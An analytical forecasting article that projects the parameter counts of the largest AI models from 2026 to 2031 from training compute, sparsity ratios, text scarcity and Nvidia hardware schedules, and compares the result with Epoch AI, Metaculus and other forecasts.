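For 2031, the forecaster assumes Feynman chips, which Nvidia has not yet released. The guess is that a gigawatt can power 450,000 processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), each with a peak speed of 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the run supplies

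11 × 450,000 × 1.4 × 10^16 × 0.4 × 7.9 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The power figures assume that a leading AI company has 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and 40 by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate of global AI capacity. Roughly a quarter to a third of a company's capacity goes into its largest training run, and the newest systems mostly serve users because they have the most memory.

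### From compute to parameters

The remaining inputs come from research described earlier. The forecaster uses the Llama 3 figure of 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, then triples it for a sparsity ratio of 8 or multiplies it by six for a ratio of 30. If training needs more than 200 trillion unique tokens, the forecaster applies the equal split.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
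| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Sparsity ratio | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Best tokens per active parameter | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Active parameters with unlimited text | 1.3 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Tokens needed at that size | 160 trillion | 900 trillion | 3 quadrillion |
| Shortfall | None | 4.5-fold | 15-fold |
| Passes over the text | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
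| Active parameters after the equal split | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

The models for the years between have 30 trillion total parameters in 2027, 650 trillion in 2029 and 790 trillion in 2030.

The sparsity ratio changes because of memory limits. With the compute available in 2026, a ratio of 30 would give a model of about 30 trillion parameters, slightly too large for the memory of that year's systems. In 2027 it would give 96 trillion, above the memory limit of 83 trillion. From 2028 the projected models fit in memory at a ratio of 30, and training compute limits their size instead.

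The jump from 10 to 240 trillion parameters startled one participant in the discussion, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model two years earlier, had perhaps 400 billion. Extra training compute accounts for a factor of 3.9, greater sparsity for 2.7 and the data shortage for 2.1. The forecaster cautioned that the jump in size overstates the progress. If sparsity and data stayed the same, a model 24 times larger would need 576 times as much compute, but compute is projected to increase only 15-fold. The forecaster expects a smaller gain in ability from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028.

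The method gives plausible but not very informative results for earlier years. For GPT-4's compute, it gives 170 billion active parameters and about 1.4 trillion in total, compared with the reported 280 billion and 1.8 trillion. For 2024, it gives 4.2 trillion in total, over three times what servers at the time could run at the target speed. This limit may be another reason models shrank after GPT-4, besides the demand for cheap serving that Erdil emphasized. For 2026, the best evidence of model size is Elon Musk's claim that his company xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters. The largest model of disclosed size, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion.

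### Where the 1.4 quadrillion comes from

With the compute projected for 2031, a dense model trained on 40 tokens per parameter would have about 30 trillion parameters. The rest of the increase to a quadrillion comes from sparsity and scarce data.

| Model trained with 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, unlimited text | 30 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Ratio of 30, unlimited text | 12 trillion | 370 trillion |
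| Ratio of 30, 200 trillion unique tokens | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

Sparsity multiplies the total parameter count by 12 while cutting the active count by more than half. The equal split then multiplies both counts by almost four. Most of the projected quadrillion parameters therefore result from how developers use their compute rather than how much they have.

A single formula combines these steps. Let C be the training compute, r the sparsity ratio, k the best number of tokens per active parameter and U the number of unique tokens. With unlimited text, the active count is √(C/(6k)). The shortfall is k times that number divided by U, and the equal split multiplies the active count by the square root of the shortfall. Multiplying by r gives

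Total parameters = r × (C/6)^(3/4) / (k^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

The formula applies whenever text is scarce. Under it, doubling the compute raises the total parameter count by 68 percent, doubling the supply of text lowers it by 29 percent, and doubling the tokens per active parameter lowers it by 16 percent. The sparsity ratio has the strongest direct effect.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

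| Changed assumption | Total parameters in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 quadrillion |
| Ratio of 8, with 120 tokens per active parameter | 450 trillion |
| Dense models need 20 tokens per parameter, not 40 | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 100 trillion unique tokens | 2.0 quadrillion |
| 1 quadrillion unique tokens | 640 trillion |
| At least 3 quadrillion unique tokens | 370 trillion |
| Developers only repeat text | 370 trillion |
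| Developers only enlarge the model | 5.5 quadrillion |
| Half the training compute | 850 trillion |
| A tenth of the training compute | 250 trillion |
| Half as many active parameters, to make serving cheaper | 710 trillion |

Several modest changes would bring the total below a quadrillion. The choice between repeating text and enlarging the model matters most, with a 15-fold range. It is also among the least certain inputs, since the equal split matched only one of the five small budgets compared earlier. Chai and Xiong found that a shortage of text makes the best model at most 25 percent larger, which would give about 460 trillion parameters here. But training would then take about 12 passes over the text, twice as many as their results support.

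Combining two changes, a ratio of 8 and repetition alone, would give the 2031 model only 140 trillion parameters. The model with 5.5 quadrillion parameters would exceed the memory limit for 2030.

Halving the number of active parameters is realistic, because the projection sets that number by training cost and leaves out the cost of serving. However, overtraining needs extra text, which would already be scarce, so the smaller model would make almost eight passes over the same 200 trillion tokens.

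The date is also sensitive to the forecaster's assumptions. Under them, a quadrillion total parameters becomes the best size at 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, which falls between the compute budgets for 2030 and 2031. A ratio of 8 raises the requirement to 6.3 × 10^29 FLOP, and a ratio of 30 with unlimited text raises it to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. At the projection's own growth rate after 2028, about 2.2-fold a year, training runs would reach this last level in 2033 or 2034.

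### The same compute as in 2021

The critic of the 2021 forecast calculated that a quadrillion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP to train. The 2026 projection reaches 1.4 quadrillion parameters with 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 700,000 times GPT-3's training compute.

The two figures are close by coincidence. The critic assumed a dense model and used a rule that called for about 52 trillion training tokens. The projected model is sparse and trains on about 770 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Under the 2022 revision, a dense quadrillion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 550 times the projected budget, because it has 21 times as many active parameters and trains on 26 times as many tokens.

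The 2026 projection doesn't support the 2021 forecast, because its date is eight years later and the model it describes would do less than a twentieth as much computation per token as a dense model with a quadrillion parameters.

### Objections to the sparsity ratio

The forecaster had earlier estimated that hardware would make models of 2 to 3 quadrillion total parameters practical by the end of 2030, but expected a size of only 1.3 quadrillion. When other participants asked why, the forecaster explained that training compute at that date would favor about 44 trillion active parameters. Filling the available memory would then require a sparsity ratio (total to active parameters) of 45 to 70, which the forecaster considered too high for the largest model anyone had tried to train.

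One participant thought the ratios in the projection were too low. Apple's experiments show that sparsity helps larger models more, and several Chinese developers already use ratios near 30. The forecaster replied that those developers design their models for older servers with room for about a trillion parameters. They lack the compute for many active parameters, so they fill the remaining memory with inactive ones. For the same total, more active parameters would make the model better. Models with higher ratios also need more tokens per active parameter, so higher ratios are less useful when text is scarce.

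The participant found this fairly convincing, at least for the largest models, but also suggested that leading companies may have far more data than outsiders assume, including code from their users. Under the projection's formula, more data would reduce the size of the best model.

Another participant questioned the claim that arbitrarily high sparsity helps when data is unlimited. With infinite data, a model could store the answer to every question in a table, and looking up an answer takes almost no computation. Any design could include such a table, so the infinite-data case is weak evidence about real networks.

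### Objections to the scaling law

The projection extends measured ratios of tokens to parameters up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The forecaster told the participant who recommended Farseer that the projection doesn't depend on any formula for the loss.

That is a large extrapolation, but an error in the ratio would have little effect on the projected parameter total. If the best ratio for the 2031 model were 960 tokens per active parameter instead of 240, the total would fall by 29 percent, to about a quadrillion. The equal split cancels most of the effect because a higher ratio also worsens the shortage of text.

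The same participant pointed out that a token of code reduces the loss much less than a token of ordinary language. If half of the 200 trillion tokens were nearly worthless for this reason, the projected model would grow to around 2 quadrillion parameters. Training would also take more than five passes over the useful text, but the forecaster considers the equal split plausible only up to four or five passes.

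### Objections about serving

The memory limits assume that a layer's experts stay within one closely connected system. Some developers already spread them more widely. DeepSeek-V3, for example, which has 671 billion total parameters, sends tokens between servers at every layer. The forecaster accepted that very large models might do the same, but doubted they could run at a good speed, because each layer would have to wait for data to cross the slower network in both directions.

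The forecaster thinks the projected sizes are closer to a minimum than a maximum. The cost of serving a model depends mostly on its active parameters and the cache, so inactive parameters add almost no cost until they no longer fit in memory. On this view, developers have little reason to leave memory unused. The argument is weaker for training, where Sarkar and colleagues found that very sparse models use chips less efficiently.

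The forecaster also estimated the 2028 model's price from that of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens. The forecaster assumes Mythos 5 is the size projected for 2026. The 2028 model would have six times as many active parameters, but computation on Rubin chips should cost 1.8 times less, so the estimate is about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. The output price is 11 times Kimi K3's. Both prices are far below Erdil's estimate of $3,000 for a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4, but Erdil assumed 2024 hardware.

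### Other estimates of training compute

The compute figure for 2031 agrees well with independent work by Epoch AI, which concluded in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI also estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest feasible training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
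| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays inside the network of chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Power is the tightest constraint. By the projection's formula, the single-site range corresponds to models of between 140 trillion and 1.8 quadrillion parameters.

Epoch AI expected a single site to supply at most about 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the projected 11-gigawatt training run would need several sites. These distant sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. The forecaster calculated that a smaller, 2-gigawatt run would need connections of 240 to 2,000 terabits per second between sites, or up to about 70 pairs of optical fibers. That seems achievable, because cables on land contain hundreds of pairs. Epoch AI likewise considered power a bigger obstacle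 than bandwidth.

A longer training run would need less power for the same compute. The forecaster assumes three months throughout, but Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than nine months stop making economic sense. Over nine months, 3.7 gigawatts would supply the same compute as 11 gigawatts over three months, and 11 gigawatts would supply three times as much. That would raise the projected size to 3.3 quadrillion parameters, more than the memory limit for 2030.

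Estimates for the early years are also in line with the projection. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about a training run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. That is slightly less compute than the projection assumes for 2026. When the question opened in September 2025, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By December, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus forecast was an 81 percent chance that an American developer would complete such a run by the deadline.

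Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that if current trends continue, the largest models in 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. Multiplying Grok 4's compute by a thousand gives 5 × 10^29 FLOP, more than twice the forecaster's figure for 2031. The largest models would then require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI thinks investment and the other trends will likely continue to 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Its 2024 study had left open whether developers would spend that much.

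The forecaster assumes that a leading company will have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. One participant asked whether this figure came from an interview in which Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts. The forecaster replied that Patel's number includes machines on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's models, and that the capacity Anthropic rents for itself is more relevant to training. The forecaster based the 3 to 4 gigawatts on several less specific clues.

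### Hardware schedules in late 2026

The memory limits depend on products that Nvidia has announced but mostly not delivered. Rubin, the first of them, is now arriving. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) puts revenue from the first production shipments at nearly $20 billion and reports that racks are running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Large volumes may take longer. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, says a memory shortage has moved the main production increase from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. The projected 2027 model has 30 trillion parameters, just above what two GB200 racks can serve, so a delay would affect it only slightly.

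Nvidia has also lowered the planned memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. Reading all 20.7 terabytes then takes 14.8 milliseconds instead of 13. A pass through four racks takes 37 of the permitted 37.5 milliseconds, so the limit of 83 trillion parameters still holds, but with almost no margin. Nvidia also reduced the speed of the links between chips, which the projection does not account for.

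A more serious problem concerns the Kyber rack, which the projection needs for its 2028 model. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributes the delay to problems with a circuit board and adds that Nvidia had dropped its stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia denied the delay, and supply-chain sources expected little effect on the chip schedule, according to Tu (2026) in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's plans were intact. But Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Nvidia did not address the rumored delay.

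If the report is right, companies will not have enough Kyber racks until about 2029, and the 240-trillion-parameter model will probably come a year late. Nvidia could instead put Rubin Ultra chips in Oberon racks. With 72 chips per rack and the same memory per chip, four racks would hold about 220 trillion parameters, slightly less than the 2028 model needs. With ordinary Rubin chips, the limit would remain at 83 trillion.

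The 2031 model has more room for delay because the first Feynman systems, planned for wide use in 2029, could already serve it. Its training also doesn't depend much on the new chip, since eleven gigawatts of Rubin chips would provide about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, enough to train a model with 1.2 quadrillion parameters. Serving it is harder. If Nvidia never joined eight Kyber racks into one system, the largest model that could be served at the target speed would have about 440 trillion parameters.

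Nvidia still plans Feynman for 2028, according to 聯合新聞網, but people in the industry have begun to wonder whether its specifications will change. Huang has since resigned, and the company is looking for a permanent successor.

### Other forecasts of model size

In *Compute Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected leading training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2027, a year earlier than in the 2026 projection. Because this was about a thousand times GPT-4's compute, Dean "naively" predicted a model with roughly 10 trillion active parameters. The 2026 projection gives 7.9 trillion for the same compute, or 3.7 trillion if training text is unlimited.

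After that the forecasts diverge. In Dean's scenario, the most capable model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the end of 2027, while its ability rises from that of a typical human researcher to far beyond any human. Better algorithms allow smaller models to do the same work, and developers no longer start large pretraining runs. More than 90 percent of training compute goes into further training of the existing model. Dean described this part as a best guess that depends on the scenario's rapid progress. Still, the 2026 projection could be wrong on this point, because it assumes that companies will keep putting a large share of their machines into pretraining ever larger models.

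Public forecasts seem to support a quadrillion parameters more directly. *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, covers models trained before 2030. In November 2025, the median forecast from 51 forecasters was 1.01 quadrillion, with a displayed range of 190 trillion to 7 quadrillion.

The question covers any machine learning model, though, and a large parameter count can mean very little. Barnett (2020), in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, asked a similar question on the same site, and it resolved as yes in March 2022, less than two years after GPT-3's release. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) excluded sparse models. Forecasters put the chance of such a dense model at 28 percent in one copy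 of the question and 15 percent in a later one. A page for Manifold's *How many parameters will the cutting edge foundation model have in 2030?* lists a related question on whether a 100-trillion-parameter model would exist by the end of 2025. Traders put the chance at 6 percent, although Metaculus had already counted one.
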